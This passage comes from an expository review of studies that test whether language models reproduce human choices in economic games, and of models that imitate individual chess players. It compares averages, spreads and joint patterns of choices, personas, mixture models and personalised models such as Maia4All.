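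The accuracy gains were small, though. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues compared seven ways of using human data, simulated data or both, and accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 80.1%. Differences in calibration were more important. Predictors trained only on simulated players gave much less reliable probabilities than those trained on people, which accuracy does not measure. Combining simulated and human data gave the best accuracy and calibration.

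The method worked best when the language models responded to the history of the game as people did. For example, after two glowing reviews have proved misleading, a customer will trust the next one less. Models that reacted mainly to the tone of the current review produced less useful training data. The predictions also became noticeably less accurate when Shapira, Madmon and colleagues let the models see only the last one or two rounds. A simulated customer therefore needs to lose trust for reasons similar to a person's, even if it differs from people in other ways.

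### Where the strategies differ

Two players can earn the same score with different strategies, so researchers have begun to fit models of behaviour to the choices of both people and language models. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and language models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their choices.

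GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human participants. GPT-4.1 earned much less, averaging 18.5 points a round, but matched people, at 27.8, when the prompt made it predict the employer's choice first. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so better forecasts cannot explain the improvement. The prompt may have stopped Gemini from repeating its choices, since the groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more.

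The theory that best fitted the human choices was that players consider how their own actions will influence the opponent. It fitted better than the theory that people randomise by a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence.

Sohail and colleagues also had 184 people and two families of language models play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent and scored higher than the human participants. The time limit may explain part of the difference, because people had at most three seconds for each move while GPT-5 could reason before answering.

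Longer games show a similar gap. Wang and colleagues ran the automatic search described earlier on records of 411 people playing up to 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 15 computer opponents, and on games that four language models played under matching conditions. The search rewarded simplicity as well as accuracy. The best programs it found for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both tracked which moves had done well and predicted the opponent's moves. Gemini's program tracked the opponent in more detail and also learned from how the moves it hadn't played would have scored. Wang and colleagues caution that a program can predict behaviour well without describing what caused it.

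In games that reward cooperation, language models differ from each other at least as much as they differ from people. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. He cites a human rate of about 37%, but the comparison is rough because that rate comes from one-shot games and his models played repeated ones.

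The final round gives a better comparison because the human figure for it also comes from repeated games. People playing a prisoner's dilemma of known length cooperate in the last round about 10% to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round, but never in the tenth. A simulated population with one Opus player for every three Gemini players would match the human rate in the last round, but neither kind of player would behave like a typical person.

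The cooperation rate also changed between versions from the same company. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A researcher who has checked one version against human data therefore has to check its replacement too.

A language model can make a human-looking choice for an unexpected reason. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that language models' offers in the ultimatum game were sometimes profit-maximising, sometimes human-like and sometimes far more generous. In the models' written reasoning, the generous offers were meant to avoid refusal. If that is the real reason, offers should fall when the other player cannot refuse. Polachek and colleagues found this drop in only half of the models they tested.

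### Better prompts or more human data

These gaps may arise because models reproduce textbook solutions. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that people depart from such solutions because their time and attention are limited, while language models can retrieve the answer and so avoid people's mistakes. This would explain why models reason deeply in the standard beauty contest, but not why some cooperate in the final round of a prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook answer is to defect. The gaps seem more likely to have several causes, so a single change to the prompt probably won't fix them all.

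In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 models with 360 combinations of settings. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but did not reproduce the mixture of shallow and deep reasoners found among people. People contribute less as the rounds of a public goods game go on, but the models' average contributions stayed level or rose.

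More specific prompts have done better. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* divides the prompt into two parts. The first explains the design of the experiment, so that the model does not have to infer the situation, and the second guides the model's reasoning about what to do. In a simple task about how price affects demand, the first part alone brought the models' answers into line with people's. Two more complicated experiments, in which participants had to interpret other people's actions, required both parts. This pattern held for GPT-5 and three other models.

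The second part requires the researcher to already have an idea of how people reason in that situation. Lee objects that if a theory has to guide the model, it is unclear what the model adds. The model can still add something, because a theory may describe how people interpret a signal without covering every wording or price. But a match obtained this way partly tests the researcher's theory, and people who reason differently would need a different prompt.

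Training on human data helps more directly. Kolluri and colleagues, cited by Teo, fine-tuned a model on answers from past social science experiments. Its predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's, and 15% closer than GPT-4o's. These results and Centaur's suggest that fine-tuning on many experiments is more dependable than adjusting a prompt. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's failure on a variation of the 11–20 game suggests that fine-tuning on one experiment is not enough.

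Neither approach removes the need to check predictions against people. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) argues that matching human results in a few examples does not justify trusting a model in related cases unless researchers can state the conditions under which the match should hold. No such conditions are known for the 11–20 game, where changing the language of the instructions changed the models' answers.

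Lee goes further and asks why anyone who has human data would need a model. The hotel game suggests an answer, because simulated players made the predictor more accurate there than human data alone could, and the human data corrected the predictor's overconfidence. A researcher who can afford only 100 participants could combine their data with simulated players in the same way, keeping some of the human data back to test the result.

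## Checking whether the model fits only the average

Suppose half the players in a ten-round game always cooperate and the other half always defect. The cooperation rate is 50% in every round. A model that treats each decision as a fair coin toss matches that rate, but it gives ten cooperative choices in a row a probability of only 1 in 1,024, although half the players do that. It also predicts that 98% of players will cooperate between two and eight times, although none of them do.

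Real averages can be almost as misleading. For example, people's first guesses in the beauty contest average about 37, but as Teo points out, they cluster near 22 to 33, with a smaller cluster around 50 and above. A model that always guessed 37 would match the average but very few of the players.

The average is enough for some purposes, such as estimating how much money players in dictator games will give away in total, but it can fail completely when people respond to each other. Suppose ten people are deciding whether to contribute to a shared project. One will contribute whatever happens, another will once one person has, another once two people have, and so on up to nine. The first contribution sets off the second, and eventually all ten contribute. If everyone instead had the average threshold of 4.5 earlier contributions, nobody would contribute.

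Wu, Peng and colleagues argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026) that researchers should decide how much variety a simulation needs before judging it. Some questions need little variety, as in Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods, where segregation appears even when everyone has the same preferences.

### Four levels of fit

A model can match people at four levels, each more demanding than the one before:

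| What the model matches | How to test it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect | Run two conditions with people and with the model, and check that the difference has the same sign | The size of the effect and both averages |
| Mean | Compare the averages in each condition, allowing for sampling error | The spread of choices around the average |
| Choice distribution | Compare the shares choosing every option | Which choices the same person makes |
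| Joint pattern | Compare each player's choices across several rounds or games | Behaviour outside those rounds and games |

The coin-tossing model passes every test except the last, because with two options the average determines the whole distribution. Scoring complete sequences shows the failure. The model's log loss for one player's ten choices is 10 × 0.69, or 6.9, while a model that gave "always cooperates" and "always defects" a probability of 0.5 each would have a log loss of 0.69.

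When the choices are amounts of money, researchers often compare distributions by their Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which the choices in one distribution would have to change to produce the other. If half of all dictators give nothing and half give $5, a model that always gives $2.50 has the right mean but a Wasserstein distance of $2.50. Squared L2 error is less suitable here because, when the actual choice is $5, it penalises a prediction of $4 as much as a prediction of $0.

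The distance needs a benchmark, since two samples of people also differ from each other. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, used experiments that at least two research teams had run separately, so they could compare the distance between the model and people with the distance between different teams' participants.

Joint patterns are harder to compare directly. Ten rounds with two options each allow 1,024 sequences, too many for a typical experiment to estimate the frequency of each. Researchers can instead compare how much cooperation rates vary between players, how often people cooperate after a partner has defected, or whether people who are generous in one game are also generous in another.

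### A Turing test for behaviour

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by asking whether a judge could tell it apart from a person in conversation. *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this idea to games. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now obsolete, played six games, 30 times in each role. The paper compared their choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, who had played on the teaching platform MobLab.

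In the test, Mei and colleagues used a calculation instead of a human judge. They drew one choice at random from the chatbot and one from the human records, and the choice that was more common among people won. As a benchmark, they also compared pairs of randomly chosen people.

| Player compared with a random person | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
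| Another random person | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |

GPT-4 beat the human benchmark on average but did worse than people in two roles. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 92% of first rounds, compared with 45% for people. As the investor in the trust game, it usually sent half the money, while people tended to send much less or much more.

GPT-4 passed overall, although its choices varied far less than people's. It offered an equal split every time, both as the dictator and as the proposer in the ultimatum game. A significant share of human dictators gave nothing, but neither chatbot ever did.

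Liang points out that a model can get the highest possible score by always giving the most common human answer. Suppose people choose A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and each answer scores the share of people who give it. A random person's answer scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 on average, while always answering A scores 0.50. In the contest, always answering A would win half the time and tie half the time against a random person. Two random people would tie 38% of the time and each win 31%.

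Mei and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that a judge who also knew the chatbot's habits would reach the opposite verdict. In the example, whenever the two answers differed, the judge would know that the answer other than A came from the person.

They also argue that it is unfair to object to the chatbot's narrow range, because they compared one chatbot's repeated answers with single answers from thousands of people. One person asked the same question 30 times might also give similar answers each time. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that GPT-4 played like a plausible person, but it does not help a researcher who wants GPT-4 to stand in for a population in which half the people choose B or C.

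A later study confirms that the test can miss clear differences. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a GPT model passed the test in every game, even though in the ultimatum game it was willing to accept significantly lower offers than people were.

### Effects without the right spread

Language models do not reliably match even the direction of an effect, which is easier to match than its size. Liu and colleagues scored direction and size separately in their benchmark of 12 published experiments. The first score estimates how often the simulation and the human study support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists and its direction. The second compares the sizes of the effects, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship.

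Across ten models with four kinds of prompt each, the best score for direction was 0.59 and the best for size was 0.29. Both came from GPT-5 Nano, but with different prompts. Many combinations of model and prompt scored between 0.2 and 0.3 for direction in the experiments on strategic games.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao found that models did better at matching the direction of human effects in nine experiments on how people manage stock, set prices and bid in auctions. The largest Qwen model they tested reproduced the reported effects in seven. In one experiment, people had to order stock before knowing how much they could sell. They ordered too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and nearly all 11 models did the same. But people's orders for the high-profit product varied widely, while even four of the strongest models mostly chose a few quantities.

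They then measured how much of the error came from the average and how much from the spread. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, differences in spread accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four experiments. In two others, the average was the main source of error, so adding variety would not have been enough.

One of the nine experiments shows how a group can display a pattern that none of its members displays. Four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase lengthens the wait for the next customer. If some customers know how good the product is, a long wait suggests good quality and a short one, like an empty restaurant, suggests poor quality.

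GPT-4 reacted only to the bad sign, a short wait. When no customer knew the quality, it always bought at the shortest wait, but when some might know, it bought only 12% of the time. At longer waits it bought much less in both cases. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reacted only to the good sign, a long wait. It bought 1% of the time at a three-week wait, rising to 51% when other customers might know the quality, but it almost always bought at the shortest wait. None of the 11 models reproduced both effects. A simulated crowd with equal numbers of these two models would show both effects on average, although no customer in it would respond to both signs.

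### Cooperation on a network

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulation with people at several levels, using the same data. It simulates an earlier experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other gave players between 2 and 16 neighbours. The experiment included control versions in which the neighbours changed every round.

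Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine open models on the grid and chose the one whose average was closest to people's, a version of Llama 4, for the remaining tests. The model's cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as in the human experiment. The researchers also calculated the share of rounds in which each player cooperated. The table gives the mean of these shares and, in brackets, their standard deviation in percentage points.

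| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The averages differ by 4 to 9 points, which is close enough for a rough forecast. But in three of the four versions, the simulated players varied less than half as much as people. The exception is the uneven network with fixed neighbours. Players there had different numbers of neighbours, so some of the variation may have come from their positions on the network.

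As a benchmark, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated players who decided whether to cooperate each round by tossing a weighted coin, with the same probability of cooperating for every player. In at least two of the four versions, the coin-tossers' cooperation rates were closer to the human distribution than Llama 4's were. The comparison favours the coin-tossers because the researchers set their probability to the human average. But the coin-tossers have no lasting differences from one another, so a useful model of a population should match the human distribution more closely than they do.

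On the grid with fixed neighbours, the Wasserstein distance from people was 0.085 for the coin-tossers and 0.081 for the best simulation. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues infer that chance can largely explain how much people differed in this version. This doesn't follow, because the two simulations may fit about equally badly. A distance of 0.085 is half the human standard deviation of 0.17.

The largest errors were in how players responded to their neighbours. Among people with fixed neighbours, the chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line was different for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. For grid players who had just cooperated, Llama 4's cooperation rates typically differed from the human rates by about 40 percentage points. For those who had just defected, Llama 4's rate moved in the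 opposite direction to the human rate as the share of cooperating neighbours rose. The overall cooperation rate looked plausible, but a planner who used this simulation to predict the effect of a few neighbours starting to cooperate could be badly wrong.

A model can also match the human average in one condition but fail to respond to a change in the rules. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Microsoft's Phi came fairly close to the human rate with fixed partners but diverged substantially when partners changed. If the two conditions had equal numbers of choices, a model that cooperated 42% of the time in both would match the overall human rate but show no difference between fixed and changing partners.

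### Playing at a fixed depth

Teo's tests of Qwen 2.5 suggest that variety is missing partly because each model tends to reason to a fixed depth. In the beauty contest, the 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the highest possible guess and taken two steps down. People take different numbers of steps, so their guesses form several peaks.

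When Teo told the same model what others had contributed in a public goods game, it responded much as people do. For every extra token in the others' average, it added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, depending on the temperature. People who match others' contributions usually add 0.5 to 0.7. But over ten rounds of actual play, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while those of the 32-billion-parameter models rose by an average of 0.15.

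Teo concludes that the models recall a level of reasoning associated with a type of game and keep using it, instead of updating their expectations from round to round. The results are consistent with this, but they come from two games and one family of older models. Newer models can change their behaviour within a game, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it stopped cooperating in the final round.

Many researchers would not notice a lack of variety because they do not measure it. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 recent simulation studies. Most compared the simulation with human data, but fewer than half assessed how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did found that simulated behaviour varied less than people's. In a separate review of strategic games, Teo could rarely extract from the published results how much models and people differed.

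### Mixtures of player types

A mixture model assumes that the population contains a few types of player, each with its own rule. The probability of a sequence of choices is

P(sequence) = Σ (share of the type) × (probability that the type produces the sequence)

where Σ means adding up over the types. With equal shares of players who always cooperate and always defect, ten cooperative choices have a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is the correct answer for the opening example.

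Researchers can estimate the types and their shares from data, but they need several choices from each person. Suppose 40% of players always cooperate, 40% always defect and 20% toss a coin. In a single round the cooperation rate is 50%, which many other mixtures would also produce. Over several rounds the types separate. If a player has cooperated three times, the probability that this player always cooperates is

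0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2 × 1/8) = 94%

The mixture then predicts a 97% chance that the player will cooperate in the fourth round, while a model without types would still predict 50%. Researchers can therefore estimate the types from early rounds and check the predictions on later ones. If the types do not improve those predictions, they may only be a convenient description of the spread.

A cruder remedy is to add players who act at random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of their simulated players with ones that cooperated or defected at random. This brought the distribution of cooperation rates closer to the human one in most versions, but slightly further away on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the error in how players responded after cooperating fell from 40 points to 26. With an error that large, the simulated players are still following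 the wrong rules, and there is little reason to think that a fifth of the human participants chose at random.

Teo instead pooled models with different settings, which raised a measure of relative dispersion from 0.109 for a single setting to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. But differences between settings need not resemble differences between people. For example, the three-billion-parameter Qwen guessed about 0.9 in the beauty contest when heavily compressed and about 44.5 when less compressed. Pooling these two versions would add a lot of variation, all of it from rounding errors in the model's parameters.

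### Varied prompts and personas

Liang suggests that a language model might represent a collection of identities, each of which appears only when a prompt elicits it. On this view, researchers should vary the prompt instead of asking the same question repeatedly.

Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations and Decipher Motivations*, did this systematically for seven roles in five games. They compared the results with choices by 68,779 people from 58 countries, and their method had two stages:

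1. For each possible choice, such as giving away 30% of the money, a language model repeatedly rewrote a description of a person until a model with that description made the choice. One description for giving nothing was of a "purely self-interested player".
2. An algorithm then selected descriptions and gave each a weight, so that the combined choices matched the human distribution as closely as possible.

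The model made only a narrow range of choices under its usual instructions to be a helpful assistant, but covered the whole human range when given the varied descriptions. Words in the descriptions, such as "generous" and "risk", accounted for between 39% and 67% of the variation in its choices, depending on the game.

A close match to the human distribution is weak evidence that the prompts capture people's motives. A researcher who has a prompt for every possible offer can reproduce any distribution, including one that no population has ever produced, by weighting each prompt by its offer's share. Xie, Mei and colleagues accept that the motives in the prompts may not be the human ones, but find it encouraging that they include motives economists have long proposed, such as fairness and caution. However, the model's training data presumably included those economists' work, so the prompts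 may mention these motives for that reason alone.

They also fitted a separate mixture to each game, so the method does not show whether generous dictators are also trusting investors. To test this, researchers could give each simulated player one description for all the games, then compare the correlations between simulated players' choices in different games with those of people who had played several of the games. The descriptions could match the distribution of choices in each game just by adding the right amount of spread, but if they also matched the correlations, they would be capturing something stable about people.

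Simpler personas can make a model's behaviour more extreme than people's. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) describes trust games in which three early chatbots played as selfish, unselfish or neutral people. The persona affected their play more than the choice of chatbot or game did. When told to be selfish, all three showed less trust and returned less than people did. When told to be unselfish, GPT-4 showed more trust and returned more than people did. A researcher could mix the two personas to get the right average, but most of the simulated players might then be more extreme than real ones.

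Occupations can act as stereotypes in the same way. When Mei and colleagues told GPT-4 to play the responder in the ultimatum game as a mathematician, it usually accepted as little as $1 out of $100, but as a legislator it usually demanded $50. They had no data on real mathematicians or legislators, so the results don't show whether people in those occupations differ in this way.

More detailed personas do not always help either. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, giving Gemini 3 Flash a full backstory for each participant raised its score for the direction of effects from 0.50 to 0.67 in experiments on individual judgement, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 in experiments on strategic games. The average over all experiments fell only from 0.54 to 0.48, which hides both changes.

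### Fitting the whole distribution

Researchers can also adjust a model's settings until its answers match the human distribution. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao varied the temperature and related settings that control how a model picks its words. This reduced the Wasserstein distance fairly consistently, and some smaller models did as well as larger ones with standard settings. Adjusting these settings is an easy way to improve a forecast of the spread of people's choices in a similar experiment. But Teo found with Qwen that a higher temperature does not add a missing group of people who reason differently.

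Asking the model to explain its reasoning first had less consistent effects and mostly changed the average rather than the spread. In one stock-ordering experiment, people ordered more when they paid for the stock themselves than when customers paid in advance. The instruction raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's average order from 9.2 to 10.0 units in the first case and from 7.9 to 9.5 in the second. Both averages moved closer to people's, but the difference between them shrank from about 1.3 units to less than 0.5. Researchers who tune a model to fit averages should therefore check again that it reproduces the difference between conditions.

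In some experiments, the model's written reasoning also showed it choosing one quantity and repeating it because demand was uncertain. People tend to react to the last round, even when it doesn't help predict the next. A model can match the overall spread of orders if each simulated player repeats a different number, even though real players all raise and lower their orders between rounds. Comparing each player's successive orders would reveal this difference, but fitting the distribution of all orders together would not.

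### Differences between groups and countries

A good overall score can hide large errors about a small group. Suppose 90% of a population cooperates 60% of the time and the other 10% cooperates 20% of the time. The overall cooperation rate is then 56%. A model that predicts 60% for everyone is off by only 4 points overall, but by 40 points for the smaller group.

The remedy is to report errors for each group and to compare the predicted difference between groups with the observed one. In this example the model predicts no difference, and the true difference is 40 points. Such tests need larger samples. In a sample of 300, only about 30 people would belong to the smaller group, so the standard error of its cooperation rate would be about 7 points. That is precise enough to reveal a 40-point error, but a 10-point error could easily go unnoticed.

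Mei and colleagues' human data came from more than 50 countries, but they compared the chatbots with all the players pooled together. Passing their test therefore does not show that a model plays like people in any one of those countries. Xie, Mei and colleagues can describe how populations differ by fitting a mixture of prompts to each one, but their method needs a population's choices first, so it does not predict how a new population will play.

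González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, tried to predict differences between societies without fitting the model to their choices. They chose six small-scale societies, including the Machiguenga, the Hadza and the Aché. For each one, a program searched the web and a language model turned the results into a profile of the society's economy, family life and values. GPT-3.5 then played the dictator and ultimatum games as a representative member of the society. It answered yes or no to every split from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and the researchers repeated each task 100 times.

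The simulated societies differed significantly from each other, and some of the differences resembled those in the field. For example, the simulated Machiguenga and Tsimane were more self-interested than the simulated Aché, which fits the real groups' offers. This is evidence that the profiles can reproduce the direction of some differences between societies.

The simulated responders also refused offers more often than the real ones. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles might reflect recent changes in these societies, such as more contact with markets, but they have no new human data to test this. Part of the gap may also be due to the method, because the simulated responders had to consider very low offers, which real responders in some of these societies, such as the Aché, rarely received.

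The simulation shows little about how people within each society differ. All 100 answers came from one profile of a typical member, so the variation between them comes from the model's randomness. Most of the variation in the human offers was within societies, so even perfect predictions of every society's average would leave most of it unexplained.

The human results had been public for years, so GPT-3.5 may have learned about them in training, which could also have helped its predictions. González Bonorino and colleagues recognise that a better test would be to simulate a society that has never played these games and then run the experiment there. They have already made one such prediction, for the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil, for whom they found no earlier experiments. In the simulation, the Yanomami are more self-interested than the other groups as dictators and proposers, but often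 refuse low offers.

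## Predicting individual people

An individual model has to predict a person's choices better than the best model of their group does, on choices that were not used to train it. A chess coach, for example, gains nothing from a model of one pupil if a model of everyone at the pupil's level predicts the pupil's moves just as well. High accuracy alone is not enough, because if 90% of a group accepts a certain offer, a model that predicts acceptance for every member will usually be right without using any information about individuals.

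A model that passes this test may still not have learned anything lasting about the player. Suppose it correctly predicts that a 1500-rated player will exchange queens early. This may be the player's style, but the player may also be weaker than the rating suggests, have been tired that week, or have exchanged queens in a few games by coincidence. Researchers can check for differences in skill by comparing players of equal strength, for tiredness by testing on games from a later month, and for coincidence by using many games.

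Chess players disagree about whether style exists. *Mixture of Masters* points out that style can only show in positions with several reasonable moves. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) defines a player's style as the probability of each game they might produce, and argues that under certain conditions different styles can always be told apart. This definition makes skill part of style, because someone who blunders more produces different games. The paper's result about estimating style from a limited number of games also assumes that the games are independent and that the player does not change, so it does not account for improvement or bad weeks.

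### Training a chess model on one player

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, expected personal models to do no better than group models. To test this, for each of 400 players, they further trained a group-level Maia network on 80% of the player's blitz games. They compared each personal model with the Maia network closest to the player's rating on games left out of training, ignoring each side's first five moves.

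| Games the player had played | Accuracy of group model | Accuracy of personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the personal models did worse than the group models, probably because they learned chance patterns in a small sample. The improvement with more games probably comes mostly from the extra data. Each row covers different people, and those who play 40,000 games could be unusually consistent, but the group model predicted them no better than it predicted the others.

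By the fifteenth move, almost every position was new to the personal models, and they still predicted better than the group models, so they had not simply memorised positions. The results were similar for games played a month after the training data ended, so a passing mood cannot explain much of the gain.

### Recognising players from their moves

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also used the models to identify players. They ran all 400 personal models on a set of games played by one unnamed player and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. Guessing at random would find the right player 0.25% of the time.

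| Games available | All moves | Without each side's first 5 moves | Without each side's first 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

A small advantage in accuracy is enough to tell two models apart when they predict many moves. Over 3,000 moves, a model that is right 55% of the time gets 1,650 correct, while one that is right 50% of the time gets 1,500. Chance typically changes each total by only about 27, much less than the gap of 150.

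With few games, much of the evidence comes from the openings, which players often repeat. The 400 players had different ratings, so skill may also help identify them. It is probably not the main clue, though, because a simple classifier that used only the size of the mistakes in a game identified at most 1.4% of players. The personal models identified 98.9% of players from only their blunders in 100 games, and 98.3% from all their moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues take this to suggest that mistakes are the most distinctive moves, but the difference is only two or three players. The result still shows that people make recognisably different mistakes, which is useful to a coach.

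### Combining a person's data with the group's

The failure with 1,000 games is an example of a general trade-off. An estimate based on only a few of one person's choices is noisy. The group average is precise, but it is biased for anyone who differs from the group. A weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either alone.

Suppose people in a dictator game give $4 on average. People's typical gifts have a standard deviation of $1, and each person's gifts vary around their own typical gift with a standard deviation of $2. The best blend for estimating someone's typical gift from n past gifts gives their own average a weight of n/(n + 4) and the group average the rest. The 4 in this weight is the variance within a person divided by the variance between people, 2²/1².

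| Past gifts | Squared error of group average | Squared error of personal average | Weight on personal average | Squared error of blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.04 |

If someone has given an average of $2 over four games, combining their personal average with the group average gives an estimate of $3 for their typical gift. With four gifts, the two averages are equally inaccurate, and combining them halves the error.

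The next gift is harder to predict because it varies around the typical gift with a variance of 4. This brings the total squared error to 5 for the group average and 4.5 for the blend, which is only 10% lower. This is one reason even a good personal model may improve move-matching accuracy by only a few points.

### Maia4All and the 250-fold saving

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* presents Maia4All, a system that needs far fewer. It builds on Maia-2, which represents each rating band by a list of 128 numbers, and gives each person a list of their own. The method has two stages:

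1. The researchers chose 1,100 prototype players, the 100 most active in each of 11 rating bands. They trained Maia-2 further on these players' games, so that it learned a list for each prototype and became more sensitive to differences between individuals.
2. A second network compares a new player's moves with those of the prototypes. The system averages the lists of the most similar prototypes, giving more weight to closer matches, and then adjusts the result to fit the new player's games.

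The second stage works much like the blend above. The prototypes provide a starting estimate, and the player's own games move it. The researchers tested the system on 110 new players, using positions from later in the year than the training games:

| Model | About 20 games per player | About 500 games per player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, no personal data | 51.46% | 51.46% |
| Maia-2 adjusted directly to the player | 51.89% | 51.95% |
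| Maia4All, starting from the rating band | 52.49% | 53.08% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.22% | 53.65% |
| The same, but adjusting the whole network | 52.97% | 53.95% |

The last two rows show the trade-off again. Adjusting the whole network works better with 500 games but worse with 20, when it is easier to fit patterns that occurred by chance.

The claim that Maia4All needs 250 times fewer games than fine-tuned Maia is based on Maia4All gaining about 1.8 percentage points with 20 games, while fine-tuned Maia needed 5,000 to gain about as much. But the researchers did not run fine-tuned Maia on the same players. The earlier study of fine-tuned Maia also reported no results between 1,000 and 5,000 games, so fine-tuning may start to help well before 5,000.

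A comparison on the same players suggests that Maia4All needs far fewer games per player. Adjusting Maia-2 directly with about 2,500 games per player gave an accuracy of 51.99%, which is lower than Maia4All achieved with 20. However, this baseline seems to have adjusted only the 128 numbers that represent each player, which limits what it could learn from so many games.

The reduction in data also applies only to each new player. The prototype players contributed up to 2,500 games each, and up to 2.75 million in total. The researchers acknowledge that a game without a large group of dedicated players could not supply this much data.

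It is also unclear how much of the 1.8 points comes from personal information. A group model trained further on the prototypes' games might have improved too, but the researchers did not test one. They also did not compare Maia4All with Maia-3, which gained 1.4 points by using earlier positions from the same game. Some of what Maia4All learns from a player's past games may already be visible in the current game.

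### Separating style from rating

Without the final adjustment to the player's own games, starting from similar prototypes gives 51.7% accuracy with 20 games, and starting from the rating band gives 50.1%. Past moves therefore contain useful information that the band does not. Some of that information may still be about skill, since one band covers everyone rated above 2000 and the matching network may estimate strength more precisely.

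A cleaner test uses players of similar strength. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modelled eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, using only their games against players outside the group. One method replaced the rating input with a list of numbers specific to each player, and the other adjusted the probabilities of the five most likely moves to suit the player's preferences. With both methods, each player's own model fitted his unseen moves better than the other seven models did.

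These players therefore have individual styles, but the gain over a general model of elite players was tiny. The first method made the moves they played about 0.7% more probable, which would raise a probability of 50% to 50.3%. About a third of this gain was not specific to the player, because the other grandmasters' lists also beat the general model on average.

Hanna then had the models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same grandmasters. The second method reproduced the real mix of openings better than the general model did, and the correct assignment of identities to models gave the closest match of all 40,320 possible assignments. Part of the improvement may come from the small number of real games per pair. The second method did not bring the proportions of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones. The first method did, but it improved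 the openings much less.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* argues that move-matching accuracy measures style poorly because it penalises natural variation in a player's choices, and proposes comparing distributions of behaviour instead. The comparison is a useful addition, but a model could attack as often as a champion and still do so in the wrong positions.

### Agents built from interviews

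Most people have no long record of play. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used interviews instead. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives and opinions. To predict a person's answer, the researchers gave GPT-4o the transcript and notes the model had written earlier in the role of an expert, such as a psychologist or a behavioural economist.

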